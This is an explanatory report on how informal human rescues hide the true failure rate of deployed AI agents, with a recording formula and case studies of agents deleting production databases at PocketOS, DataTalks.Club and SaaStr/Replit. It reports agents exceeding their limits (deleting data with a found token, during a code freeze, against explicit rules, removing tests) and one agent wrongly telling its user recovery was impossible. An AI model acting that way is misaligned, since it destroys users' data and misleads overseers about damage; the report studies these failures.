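# Human rescues and the hidden failure rate of deployed AI agents

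## What is a rescued failure, and which rate does it hide?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. When an agent makes a mistake, a person often prevents or reverses the harm. Such a mistake is a *rescued failure*. Rescued failures make it hard to know how reliable agents are, because public records of AI failures rely heavily on news reports of harm, and a successful rescue leaves little harm to report.

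In an invented example, an office worker asks an agent to clear old drafts from a shared drive, and the agent deletes the folder of current client contracts instead. A colleague who cannot open a contract asks around, remembers copying the folder to a laptop the week before, and puts it back. Everyone is working again within half an hour, and nobody files a ticket or tells the vendor.

A *run* is the whole task, from the worker's request to the agent's last action, and is the usual unit for a rate. The deletion is a *failure*, meaning an agent action that departs from what its user intended and could cause harm. If no harm occurs, whether because someone stepped in or by luck, the failure is a *near miss*. If harm occurs and someone later reverses it, wholly or in part, the failure is a *recovered loss*. Whether the deletion is a near miss or a recovered loss depends on whether half an hour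 without the contracts counts as harm, but it is a rescued failure either way. The rescue was *informal*, since no procedure, contractual obligation or designed safeguard guaranteed that a copy would be on a laptop.

The idea of informal rescue is older than AI agents. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004), a report on data standards for American health care, uses a model by the safety researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf. In this model, an initial failure creates a dangerous situation that the official barriers, such as double-checks or standby equipment, do not resolve. The second set of barriers is informal and mainly human. Somebody detects the problem, understands it and corrects it before it does damage.

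Other writers on AI define "failure" and "incident" differently. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy based on 695 documented incidents, defines a failure as a breakdown with negative consequences for the people involved, so a perfectly rescued mistake would not qualify. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on what an AI "incident" is; their own working definition includes near misses as well as harm. The glossary of *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) limits "incident" to events that end in a loss. Two published incident rates can therefore differ a good deal just because one includes rescued cases.

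### Where the boundaries blur

The line between ordinary correction and rescue is blurry. People correct agents all the time, usually for reasons unrelated to danger. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts. If every objection counted as a failure, coding agents would appear to fail about half the time. The definition includes the words "could cause harm" to exclude corrections such as a request for a different variable name. Many cases are still unclear, such as a wrong edit that would have caused trouble only if someone had shipped it.

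It is also unclear when harm begins. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 episodes from public bug reports about three coding agents. In one, a developer had written rules forbidding Google's Gemini CLI from deleting branches (separate lines of work in a code repository), and the tool listed 14 such rules as active. The agent still deleted a local branch twice, and the developer restored it from a remote copy. Yan coded the outcome as material local damage despite the recovery. Yan separately coded the potential outcome as worse, because deleting a local branch permanently destroys any work that hasn't been uploaded. Under the definitions above, this is a recovered loss, though someone who looked only at the final state of the repository might call it a near miss or not see a failure at all.

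Hospital researchers facing the same problem have separated errors by whether they reached the patient, rather than by whether they caused harm. *Defining near misses* (Kessels-Habraken et al., 2010) analysed 143 error-handling processes in two Dutch hospitals. It found that people handled errors stopped before they reached the patient significantly differently from errors that did reach the patient, whether or not the patient was harmed. The equivalent test for an agent would be whether its action took effect. That is easier to determine from a log than harm is, but it would put the restored contracts in the same class as contracts lost permanently.

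Rescue and luck are also hard to separate. AHRQ PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US health-research agency, describes a nurse who gives one patient's pills to the patient in the next bed, who recognises the mistake and hands them back. This was a rescue because a person caught the error, but it was also luck because a confused patient would have swallowed the pills. The laptop copy was likewise both rescue and luck. Trained judges can't be relied on to settle such cases. According to the primer, reviewers who read the same patient charts usually agree only moderately on whether an adverse event happened. Near misses are harder to judge because reviewers must also decide what would have happened otherwise.

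Finally, the rate depends on what counts as one failure. The Gemini agent deleted the branch twice, which could be one failure or two. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this question as unsettled, along with the point at which a near miss becomes a realised incident. Either way of counting works for a rate, as long as the analyst uses it consistently.

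### Failure rate, lasting harm and total cost

People discussing agent safety tend to conflate three quantities. The *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by the number of runs. The *rate of lasting harm* counts only the failures whose damage nobody prevented or fully reversed. The *total burden* includes the lasting damage, the disruption from losses before they were recovered, and the time people spent noticing, diagnosing and repairing failures.

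If colleagues catch every failure and undo all the damage, a register of lasting harms will correctly show zero. An agent that fails in one run out of ten would then have the same record as one that never fails, so the register is a very poor guide to the failure rate. It also leaves out the hours colleagues spend catching failures and undoing the damage.

Medicine gives some idea of how much more common failure can be than harm. The Institute of Medicine put near misses at 7 to 100 times the number of adverse events, citing work that goes back to 1931. Wei and Heim cite another estimate of up to 300 times, and a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. But the hospital percentages depend on which incidents staff reported, and near misses in medicine include errors that did no harm only by luck. Nobody knows whether failures by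 AI agents in offices follow a similar pattern to drug errors on hospital wards.

Rescuing an agent sometimes takes little time. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), users intervened 29 times, for about five minutes each, while a team of agents translated the programs. Ten interventions only clarified the task. Six corrected agents that had gone off track, including one that had removed 21 tests it was supposed to update, so correction in this narrow sense took about half an hour. Yan's episodes seem to have been more of a burden, because recovery often required working out which of several records of the files was correct, and restoring a system doesn't by itself restore its owner's trust.

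### The recording formula

A record of failures, such as an incident database or a company's ticket system, adds one more filter. The number of events in it is

recorded events = n × f × [(1 − r) × a + r × b]

where n is the number of runs, f the failure rate, r the *rescue rate* (the share of failures that people rescue), and a and b the *recording shares*: a is the share of unrescued failures that enter the record, b the share of rescued ones. The product n × f is the number of failures. The bracket is the average chance that a failure gets recorded, weighted by how many failures fall on each side of the rescue. If one run can contain several failures, f is the average number per run and the formula holds unchanged.

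This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Agents fail in 0.2% of 1,000,000 runs, and people rescue 95% of those failures. The record includes half of the unrescued failures and 1% of the rescued ones.

| | Failures | Recording share | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrescued | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Rescued | 1,900 | 1% | 19 |
| Total | 2,000 | 3.45% | 69 |

Someone who divided the 69 events by the million runs would get a failure rate of 0.0069%, which is 29 times too low. Rescue is not to blame for all of that. Even without any rescues the record would hold only half of the failures, so a factor of 2 comes from ordinary under-recording. The remaining factor, about 14.5, comes from rescue, and it equals

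1 ÷ [(1 − r) + r × (b ÷ a)] = 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 14.5.

This expression depends only on the rescue rate and the ratio of the two recording shares. If people recorded the same share of rescued failures as of unrescued ones, b would equal a, the factor would be 1, and rescues would not distort the count however common they were. But b is probably much smaller than a. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of public disclosures, notes that controls that work are seldom reported, and a colleague who steps in to rescue a failure is a kind of control.

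The same record is much more complete for lasting harm. If every unrescued failure does lasting damage and every rescue is complete, the record holds 50 of the 100 lasting harms. Under the same conditions, a rescue rate of 100% would leave no lasting harm, and the record would hold 20 of the 2,000 failures. Both conditions are simplifications, because some unrescued failures do no harm, as when an agent deletes a folder that nobody needed, and some rescues recover only part of the loss.

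The mix of recorded cases is also misleading. Rescued failures make up 19 of the 69 events, or 28%, so a reader of the record would think that people rescue about one failure in four, when they rescue 19 in 20. Readers also can't infer the failure rate from the total alone, because an agent with 138 failures, none of them rescued and half of them recorded, would also produce 69 events while failing less than a fourteenth as often.

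Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) come closest to this formula in the published literature on AI incidents. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, they point out that a raw count mixes three factors: how readily people report, how much the systems are used (*exposure*, here the number of runs), and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. The recording formula splits the harm rate into failure and rescue, and lets readiness to report depend on whether a rescue took place. Without that split, fewer harms per run could mean either that the agent fails less often or that people rescue more of its failures.

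### The Bayesian decomposition

Others have separated failure from harm in order to price risk. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss per decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure turns into harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average size of the loss when there is harm. If nothing is lost without harm, the expected loss is the probability of harm times the average loss given harm. If harm requires a failure, the probability of harm is P(F) times P(H | F, A). This also assumes that the automation level does not affect how often the system fails, which the authors concede may not hold, for example if highly automated systems get more testing.

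In one stylised example, a lender uses AI to decide 1,000 credit applications a month, with a 3% failure rate. With little human oversight, 85% of the failures become harmful incidents, or 25.5 a month. With human review of all approvals above $10,000, only 15% do, or 4.5 a month. At $50,000 an incident, the expected monthly loss falls from $1,275,000 to $225,000. The system fails 30 times a month in both cases, so anyone who tracked only incidents could mistake the 82% drop for an improvement in the model.

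P(F) corresponds to f, and P(H | F, A) to 1 − r, provided that every unrescued failure does harm. The decomposition has no recording shares because it covers all losses, whether or not anyone records them. It also treats repair differently, because Srivastava and Sah assume that harm is certain once a failed output takes effect. P(H | F, A) then becomes the probability that the output is executed. This assumption fits a loan that a reviewer stops before approval, but not the deleted contracts. The agent did execute that deletion, so the deletion counts as a harm in the model, and the colleague's repair can only reduce the size of the loss. Repair of this sort may be common with coding agents. In 16 of Yan's 30 episodes, people noticed the problem only after damage had occurred, and no report described anyone noticing before the action began. However, Yan selected episodes with real consequences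 and so would have missed many early catches.

Estimating the failure rate from harm is risky, as one of Srivastava and Sah's own calculations shows. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty software. Srivastava and Sah assume that 90% of failures would cause harm and that $500 million was at stake, and infer that P(F), the probability of failure, was about 0.98 per deployment. But their formula describes an average over many deployments, and this was a single loss. A firm whose deployments fail once in a thousand times could have suffered the same loss. The paper's general advice is sounder. It recommends measuring P(F) from tests with known error rates, or from monitoring that logs the failures people catch before execution.

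They also define total cost as the sum of the expected loss, the cost of automation and the cost of human oversight. In the credit example, the lender spends $100,000 a month on reviewers hired for that oversight. Informal rescues have no budget line, so the agent looks cheaper than it is unless somebody estimates the hours spent on them.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, makes a similar split for a narrower class of failures, namely actions outside the scope an operator has approved. The chance that such an action takes effect is the chance that the agent attempts it times the chance that the environment lets it through. Bouke counts each blocked attempt as a separate event, after which the run continues, and warns that unrecorded attempts make the estimated chances too low. The barrier is usually a permission or an isolated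 test environment rather than a person. Bouke does not claim that the two factors are independent, since what an agent attempts depends on what its environment offers and on what has already blocked it. The same holds for f and r, because when a person halts an agent early in a run, the agent has fewer chances to fail later.

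## Who rescues failed agents, and what does a rescue take?

Between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted the live databases of three small organisations: SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. All three got their data back. These cases are public because the founders had an audience and a striking story to write about online, so the cases are a poor sample of rescues in general. But the accounts are detailed enough to show who rescued the data and what that took.

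### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also permitted deletions. The volume held the live production database and its backups, all of which were deleted in nine seconds.

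This happened on Friday 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Within ten minutes Crane had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. Cooper replied that such a deletion shouldn't be possible, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

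On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had restored the data. Cooper later confirmed to ABC News that his team restored it 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

PocketOS was without its data for roughly two days, from Friday afternoon to Sunday. Leib places the deletion only one day before the recovery, but Crane's own post, written on the Saturday, puts it on the previous afternoon. Crane had been waiting 30 hours when he wrote that post. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) treats those 30 hours as the length of the outage, and also lists "significant data loss". Railway's figure of 30 minutes is for the repair, and it may leave out work that engineers did before Cooper and Crane spoke.

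Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Besides any backups customers set up, Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. The agent's command had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on screen. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again with all its data, so PocketOS seems to have lost no records permanently. Someone presumably still had to merge the weekend's bookings into the restored database.

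Railway was probably not obliged to do any of this. It kept the disaster backups to protect customers against failures of its own equipment, and its documentation warned that deletions through its API (the interface through which programs send it commands) were permanent. The rescue was therefore informal, even though the backup it relied on was carefully designed. Railway then changed the API to hold deleted volumes for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did, so a customer who suffers the same deletion today can rely on a procedure.

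### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. His newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, published in March 2026, gives a timeline of the incident. On the evening of 26 February, he was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to put a new website on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list, called the state file, of what it manages.

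Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing course platform and began to build a duplicate of it. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive, which added the real platform to Terraform's record. It then proposed destroying everything in that record with one command, because this would be simpler than deleting items separately. Grigorev hadn't noticed that the agent had replaced the state file, and he let it go ahead.

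At about 11 p.m. he found that the course site was down. He told the software company Rootly in an interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he didn't panic at first because AWS made a backup at 2 a.m. every night. But the command had deleted the backups along with the database. The AWS console still listed the creation of the latest backup, but nothing opened when he clicked on it.

Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill and promised a response within an hour when a live system was down. AWS support answered in about 40 minutes and found a copy of the database that he couldn't see. After a call of up to an hour, the support engineer passed the case to an internal team. The copy appeared in Grigorev's account about 24 hours after the deletion, and he used it to rebuild the database, including a table of course answers with 1,943,200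 rows.

Grigorev wrote that AWS had restored everything. If the copy was the 2 a.m. backup, it would have lacked whatever students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion, but the previous two and a half years of coursework were safe. He expected to lose the older courses permanently without the copy.

This rescue was partly formal, because Grigorev had paid for a support plan that entitled him to a quick answer from AWS. But nothing in his account of the incident suggests that the plan obliged AWS to keep a hidden copy of a database after its owner's command had deleted it, and he hadn't known that AWS did so.

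### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's AI agent. Replit also hosted the app and its database. The agent deleted the production database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. SaaStr said the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

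The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. LatestLY reproduced his posts about the deletion and the successful rollback, both dated 18 July.

Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it manually, while an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog post, credited Replit. Lemkin's own posts are the better evidence, since he wrote them at the time and had no obvious reason to play down Replit's help. The two accounts are also fairly close, because he used a Replit feature to recover the data.

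Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly on 20 July, after the rollback had worked. According to NDTV, he said users could restore a project with one click if the agent made a mistake. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

Replit had designed a safeguard for this kind of mistake, so the rescue wasn't informal, but it still depended on Lemkin doubting the agent's answer. If he had accepted it, he would have given up on data that he could have restored. He told Fortune that he had relied too much on what the agent said about the damage, and that next time he would challenge it. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, which includes *Report 5578*, still has "Leading to Loss of Production Data" in its title.

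### Users, colleagues, vendors and outsiders

Users were the first to respond in all three cases, but they could repair the damage themselves only if they could reach a surviving copy. Lemkin could, and so could the developer in Yan's collection who restored a deleted branch from a remote repository. Crane and Grigorev knew within minutes that something was badly wrong but could do little except ask for help. A repair can also require permission. According to Replit's current documentation, only people with editing rights can restore a database, so a colleague with read-only access who spots the damage has to find someone else to undo it.

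Colleagues appear very little in these stories. Grigorev runs the course platform alone. He told Rootly that, with no other developers, he saw no point in keeping his test and live systems in separate projects, which is partly why one command could destroy both. At PocketOS, Crane wrote that "we" had restored the old backup and were rebuilding the missing records, so staff may well have shared the work. Colleagues may often rescue agents without it being reported, since small fixes, such as restoring a folder in half an hour, rarely make the news.

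The company asked for help after an agent fails is often not the one that could improve the agent. Hosting companies recovered the data for PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, and neither had made the agent involved. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about the PocketOS deletion, even after Railway had restored the data and changed its policies. The host may not know that an agent was involved unless the customer mentions it. Abdelwahab explained that Railway's API had accepted the agent's request as it would have accepted one from an ordinary deployment script.

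The rental companies were outsiders, yet they did some of the most laborious work. They hadn't chosen to use a coding agent, and many probably didn't know that PocketOS used one, but Crane wrote that every one of them was doing emergency manual work. Their rescue was also the least complete, because they were reconstructing bookings from traces in other systems. Strangers sometimes help too. Railway's support forum can open a customer's request to other users and offer a small cash reward for a solution.

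### What vendor goodwill depended on

Railway and AWS could help only because they had kept copies that their customers couldn't see. An agent that holds all of a customer's credentials can't easily delete a hidden copy. But the customer can't tell whether a loss is permanent until someone at the vendor who knows where to look checks for a copy.

Even Railway's staff seem to have been unsure which backups existed. In *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (grygoriiperkhun9075, 2026), a customer asked in March 2026 for a backup of files that had disappeared after a subscription lapsed. An employee replied that Railway kept no automatic snapshots or backups, apart from a 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes. Abdelwahab's post about the disaster backups appeared the following month. The employee may have meant only backups that customers can use, or may not have known about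 the disaster backups, or Railway may have introduced them after that reply.

The closest comparison with PocketOS is a request from 13 April, eleven days before Crane's database disappeared. In *Postgres volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026), a customer on Railway's paid Pro plan, had deleted the wrong volume with the same API command that Cursor's agent would later use, and asked whether any internal snapshot survived. An employee answered that the command deleted data immediately and permanently, and the forum software later marked the request as solved because nobody had added to it. This customer's loss appears to have been permanent, even though Crane's data was fully recoverable after the same kind of loss at the same company that month. However, the employee also mentioned a duplicate thread, so the customer may have received more help elsewhere.

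Other customers got similar answers. In *URGENT*, delfinaspais-cl (2025), also on the Pro plan, reported losing all the data in a database after an automatic migration from Cursor, and was told that without an earlier backup the data would be gone. In *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, davidmreed, on the cheaper Hobby plan, learned that Railway couldn't recover volumes after user-initiated deletions. These threads probably make Railway look less helpful than it was, since customers whose problems support solved privately had no reason to post. But they show that before late April 2026, customers couldn't count on the treatment PocketOS received.

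Paying for an upgrade clearly helped Grigorev. In the Rootly interview he said that he couldn't open a technical ticket without upgrading, but in his written account he opened a ticket, heard nothing, and upgraded to get a faster answer. Either way, the upgrade got him to the people who found the copy. At Railway, a paid plan didn't guarantee help. One Pro customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that Railway's built-in agent had deleted a disk holding about 400 MB of production backups. Nobody replied in the thread, and the customer eventually marked it as solved without explaining how. In *Major postgres issue stemming from outage and agent mess ups*, jeffreymachlin made a similar complaint about the agent and had no access to support on the Hobby plan. That request got no replies either.

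Such complaints aren't always accurate reports of what an agent did. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) believed that the agent had erased everything. Railway's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed the changes as discarded, so the deletion had never taken effect. If the bot was right, this was a near miss. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, siriuswitje (2026) also blamed the agent. About a week later, a reply on the forum confirmed that the data was intact and attributed the problem to a platform outage.

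It is unclear whether Railway rescued PocketOS because Crane's post went viral. The recovery came the day after Crane published the post, which had more than 6.8 million views by the time of Leib's article. But no one at Railway has given the publicity as a reason, and engineers may have been working on the problem since Friday. Crane said that Cooper stepped in the moment he found out. That is hard to reconcile with Cooper's earlier reply on X, unless Cooper hadn't understood how serious the loss was. The other two recoveries owed little to publicity. AWS restored Grigorev's database before he published his account, and Lemkin ran his rollback two days before Masad's public reply.

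The PocketOS case did change what other customers asked for. In May 2026, docrocket-mad cited it in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a request for a search of Railway's disaster backups. The customer ran a children's science education business and had lost its bookings and financial records. Here a command had destroyed the tables inside the database but left the volume in place. The reply was that Railway's safeguards covered deleted volumes and couldn't reverse individual database commands. It didn't answer the customer's question of whether an off-site copy from before the deletion existed. The thread carried a $20 reward, but with no recovery from Railway, the customer began reconstructing the data from the database's log of changes.

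Deleted volumes are now much easier to recover. Railway emails workspace administrators a link that cancels the deletion if they use it within 48 hours, according to a support reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. A small customer can use the link without knowing the chief executive or attracting attention. This should raise the rescue rate among Railway's customers even if agents delete volumes just as often. The rescue rate therefore depends on the host as well as the agent, so a figure measured at one company may be badly wrong for another.

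### What the rescues cost

Railway's repair took half an hour, roughly 1% of the about two days that PocketOS was disrupted. Most of the manual work happened because nobody could tell Crane on Friday that the data still existed. He also contacted lawyers and expected the billing records to take weeks to sort out, because newer customers were in Stripe but not in the three-month-old database. The full recovery presumably shortened that job.

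The incident left DataTalks.Club with a day offline, a night of support calls and a larger AWS bill. Grigorev also spent much of the following day working to prevent a repeat. He turned on deletion protection, stored backups where Terraform couldn't reach them, and set up a nightly test that restores the latest backup and checks that the database works. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and instead reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. The agent therefore saves him less time than before, but he told Rootly that he didn't want to go back to working without one.

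Replit responded to its agent's mistake with a refund and a weekend of engineering work. Masad said that the company had begun separating test databases from production ones, so that an agent working on an app could no longer delete the app's production data. The Stack quoted him as saying that this would prevent such deletions "categorically".

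## Why do people leave rescued failures unreported?

The founders of SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS all wrote publicly about their agents deleting data, but people who quickly restore a shared folder rarely write about it. Nobody has measured how many people who rescue a failed agent leave the failure unreported. Safety researchers have studied the same kind of underreporting in factories and hospitals, and they needed another source, such as a diary, a survey or an observer on the ward, to find what the official reports left out.

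### Errors missing from a chemical plant's database

*Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004) describes a gap of this kind at a chemical plant in the Netherlands with about 200 employees. The plant's near-miss system had been running for about seven years. Staff could use it without fear of punishment, and they filed an average of two reports a day. But a sample of 50 reports included very few errors that the reporters had made themselves, and none of those errors were among the failures that staff had successfully recovered from.

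Either the operators seldom made such errors or they didn't report them. To find out, the researchers asked everyone on one of the plant's five shifts to keep a diary for 15 working days, and 21 of the 24 operators did. Each time they realised they had recovered from a mistake of their own, they noted on a short form what had gone wrong, what could have happened, who had noticed and how they had put it right. They also noted whether they would have reported the event to the plant's normal system, and why. The forms were confidential and didn't go to the plant's managers.

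The operators recorded 33 recoveries and said they would have reported three of them, or 9%. Each operator recovered from their own mistakes about once every ten working days, while the plant's normal system received roughly one report of any kind per employee every hundred days. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because employees have days off and operators probably have more chances to make a dangerous mistake than office staff do. But those reasons alone don't easily explain such a large difference.

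The database was missing the events that people had fixed most completely. On average, the operators judged the potential consequences of these events to be as serious as those of the incidents people normally reported, but the missing events left less damage. Three of the recovered errors left a minor delay, one a minor loss of production or quality, and one a small repair bill. Of the 50 reports from the normal system, 20 involved minor repair costs, and in 14 the hazard had persisted for a significant time before anyone corrected it.

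The operators gave reasons for 25 of the events they would not have reported or were unsure about. Some thought there was nothing to learn, because everyone already knew about the confusing situation that had caused the error. Others thought that the system wasn't meant for such events, that a full recovery made a report unnecessary, or that the mistake had had no consequences. One was too busy. Nobody mentioned fear or shame, which surprised some of the managers and safety staff. Most of the employees the researchers had consulted beforehand had thought that operators might be afraid or ashamed.

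The absence of fear may be a sign of a healthy plant, but it may also be partly an artefact, since an operator who was ashamed of a mistake could have left the form blank. With only 33 events, the true share that operators would report could lie anywhere between about 2% and 24%, even if the events were independent. The 9% figure is also based on what people said they would have done, and it covers only errors that the operators made, noticed and corrected.

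This is still one of the few direct estimates of the share of rescued failures that enter a record, which is b in the recording formula. If b were 9% instead of the 1% in the invented example above, rescue would make the count too low by a factor of about 4.5 rather than 14.5. But the plant had a seven-year-old reporting system and a promise of no punishment, and most offices that use AI agents probably have nothing similar for agent failures.

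### Operating-room nurses in Nanchong

A much larger survey shows what happens when people do fear the consequences. Between February and May 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues invited all 2,612 eligible operating-room nurses at a two-campus hospital in Nanchong, China, to fill in an anonymous questionnaire, and analysed 2,200 responses (*Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, 2026). The questionnaire's definition of a near miss included lucky escapes as well as rescues.

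Of the 2,200 nurses, 1,551 (70.5%) had seen at least one near miss in the past 12 months, but only 478 of those (30.8%) had formally reported one. The most common near miss was a discrepancy in the count of instruments, sponges or needles, which 47.3% of the 1,551 had seen.

The 30.8% is the share of nurses who filed at least one report, not the share of near misses reported. A nurse who saw eight near misses and reported one counts as a reporter. Li and colleagues didn't estimate the share of near misses reported, because the questionnaire recorded numbers only in bands such as "2–5" and "6–10". Using the middle of each band, and 12 for the open-ended top one, gives a rough estimate of 6,600 near misses seen and 1,260 reported, or 19%. Other values within the bands would give anything from about a tenth to a little over a third. These are shares of sightings, since several nurses can see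 the same event and leave one of them to report it. Counting events would require another source, such as a review of patients' records.

The nurses' reasons were very different from the operators'. When asked about seven possible barriers, 63% of all respondents agreed that fear of blame kept them from reporting, 57% cited lack of time, and 56% feared damage to working relationships. Only 36% thought that errors received a fair response without punishment. The difference may come partly from the questions, since the operators wrote down their own reasons for staying silent about particular events, while the nurses agreed or disagreed with a list that included fear. The situations also differ. A nurse's report may implicate a surgeon, and only a third of the nurses felt comfortable questioning one, whereas the operators were deciding whether to report themselves, in a system that promised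 not to punish them.

How well the reporting system worked also seemed to matter. Li and colleagues gave each nurse a combined score for whether they knew how to report, found reporting easy, received feedback and believed that reports prevented harm. A nurse whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 2.2 times the odds of having reported a near miss, after adjustment for barriers, workload and other factors. A general willingness to speak up made no clear difference after the same adjustment. Only 36% of nurses found reporting easy and 23% said they got feedback, while 28% found the definition of a near miss unclear.

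These associations don't show that a better form would produce more reports. Nurses who report learn how to do it and are more likely to get feedback, so the causation could run the other way. Li and colleagues partly tested this by looking separately at the two questions a nurse could answer without ever having reported. Knowing how to report and finding it easy were each still associated with reporting, though somewhat less strongly than feedback was. The survey also covers only one hospital and relies on nurses' memories of a full year.

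### Fixing the problem and moving on

Both the diary and the survey depend on people noticing that something worth mentioning has happened. Busy people may fix a problem without thinking of it as an incident. Tucker and Edmondson (2003) observed this for *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, when they followed 26 nurses at nine American hospitals for 239 hours. They later interviewed 12 nurses.

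They saw 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, such as a nurse forgetting a patient's medication for a whole shift. The other 166 were what they called problems, in which something a nurse needed was missing, broken or wrong, or something got in the way. In 93% of the problems, the nurse did what was needed to continue the patient's care, but neither told anyone responsible nor looked into the cause. For example, one night-shift nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. This solved the problem in a few minutes, but it may have left the other unit short, and the people who supplied the linen did not find out about the shortage.

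Tucker and Edmondson call this *first-order* problem solving. In *second-order* problem solving, the worker also does something about the cause. They counted merely drawing someone's attention to the problem as second-order, yet only 7% of responses qualified. In one of these, a nurse had received a small child from intensive care, still asleep on a specialised bed that should have stayed there. When the unit asked for the bed back, she returned it and also rang the unit's manager to explain the mistake, so that it wouldn't happen again. She began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

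Nine of the ten nurses whom the researchers followed for a full shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average, so they weren't lazy or indifferent. Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals usually regard as good: a culture in which each nurse takes personal responsibility for solving problems, staffing so efficient that nobody has time to look for causes, and units that run without a manager close by. Most of the nurses they interviewed thought their managers expected them to cope with daily disruptions on their own. Many also found it satisfying to get around an obstacle, which gave them even less reason to involve anyone else.

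The nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures that the hospitals could have prevented. Managers who rely on reports would learn of almost none of this lost time.

The 93% isn't the share of near misses that go unreported, because most of the problems were missing supplies or information, and few could have hurt anyone. Nurses might report errors more often, since errors can be more serious, or less often, since errors carry more stigma. The sample was also unusual because Tucker and Edmondson chose hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing, except for the first, a small community hospital that accounted for about a third of the hours. If nurses at excellent hospitals seldom pass problems on, nurses elsewhere probably don't do much better.

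Observers did the counting, so the study doesn't depend on the nurses remembering or admitting anything. It also suggests another way the three database cases are unrepresentative. The protections that Grigorev, Railway and Replit added afterwards were second-order responses to large, frightening losses. A worker who restores a folder in a few minutes has much less reason to look for the cause.

### When a near miss looks like a success

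People can also notice a near miss and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In experiments reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure differed significantly. Chance had helped avert failure in the near misses, so the participants were giving the manager credit for luck.

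In a second set of studies, participants with information about a near miss chose a riskier option than those without it. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the probability people calculate from the risk they feel. Near misses lowered the felt risk, but people didn't necessarily lower their estimate of the probability. Someone could therefore estimate the same chance of failure as before and still behave as if it had become less likely.

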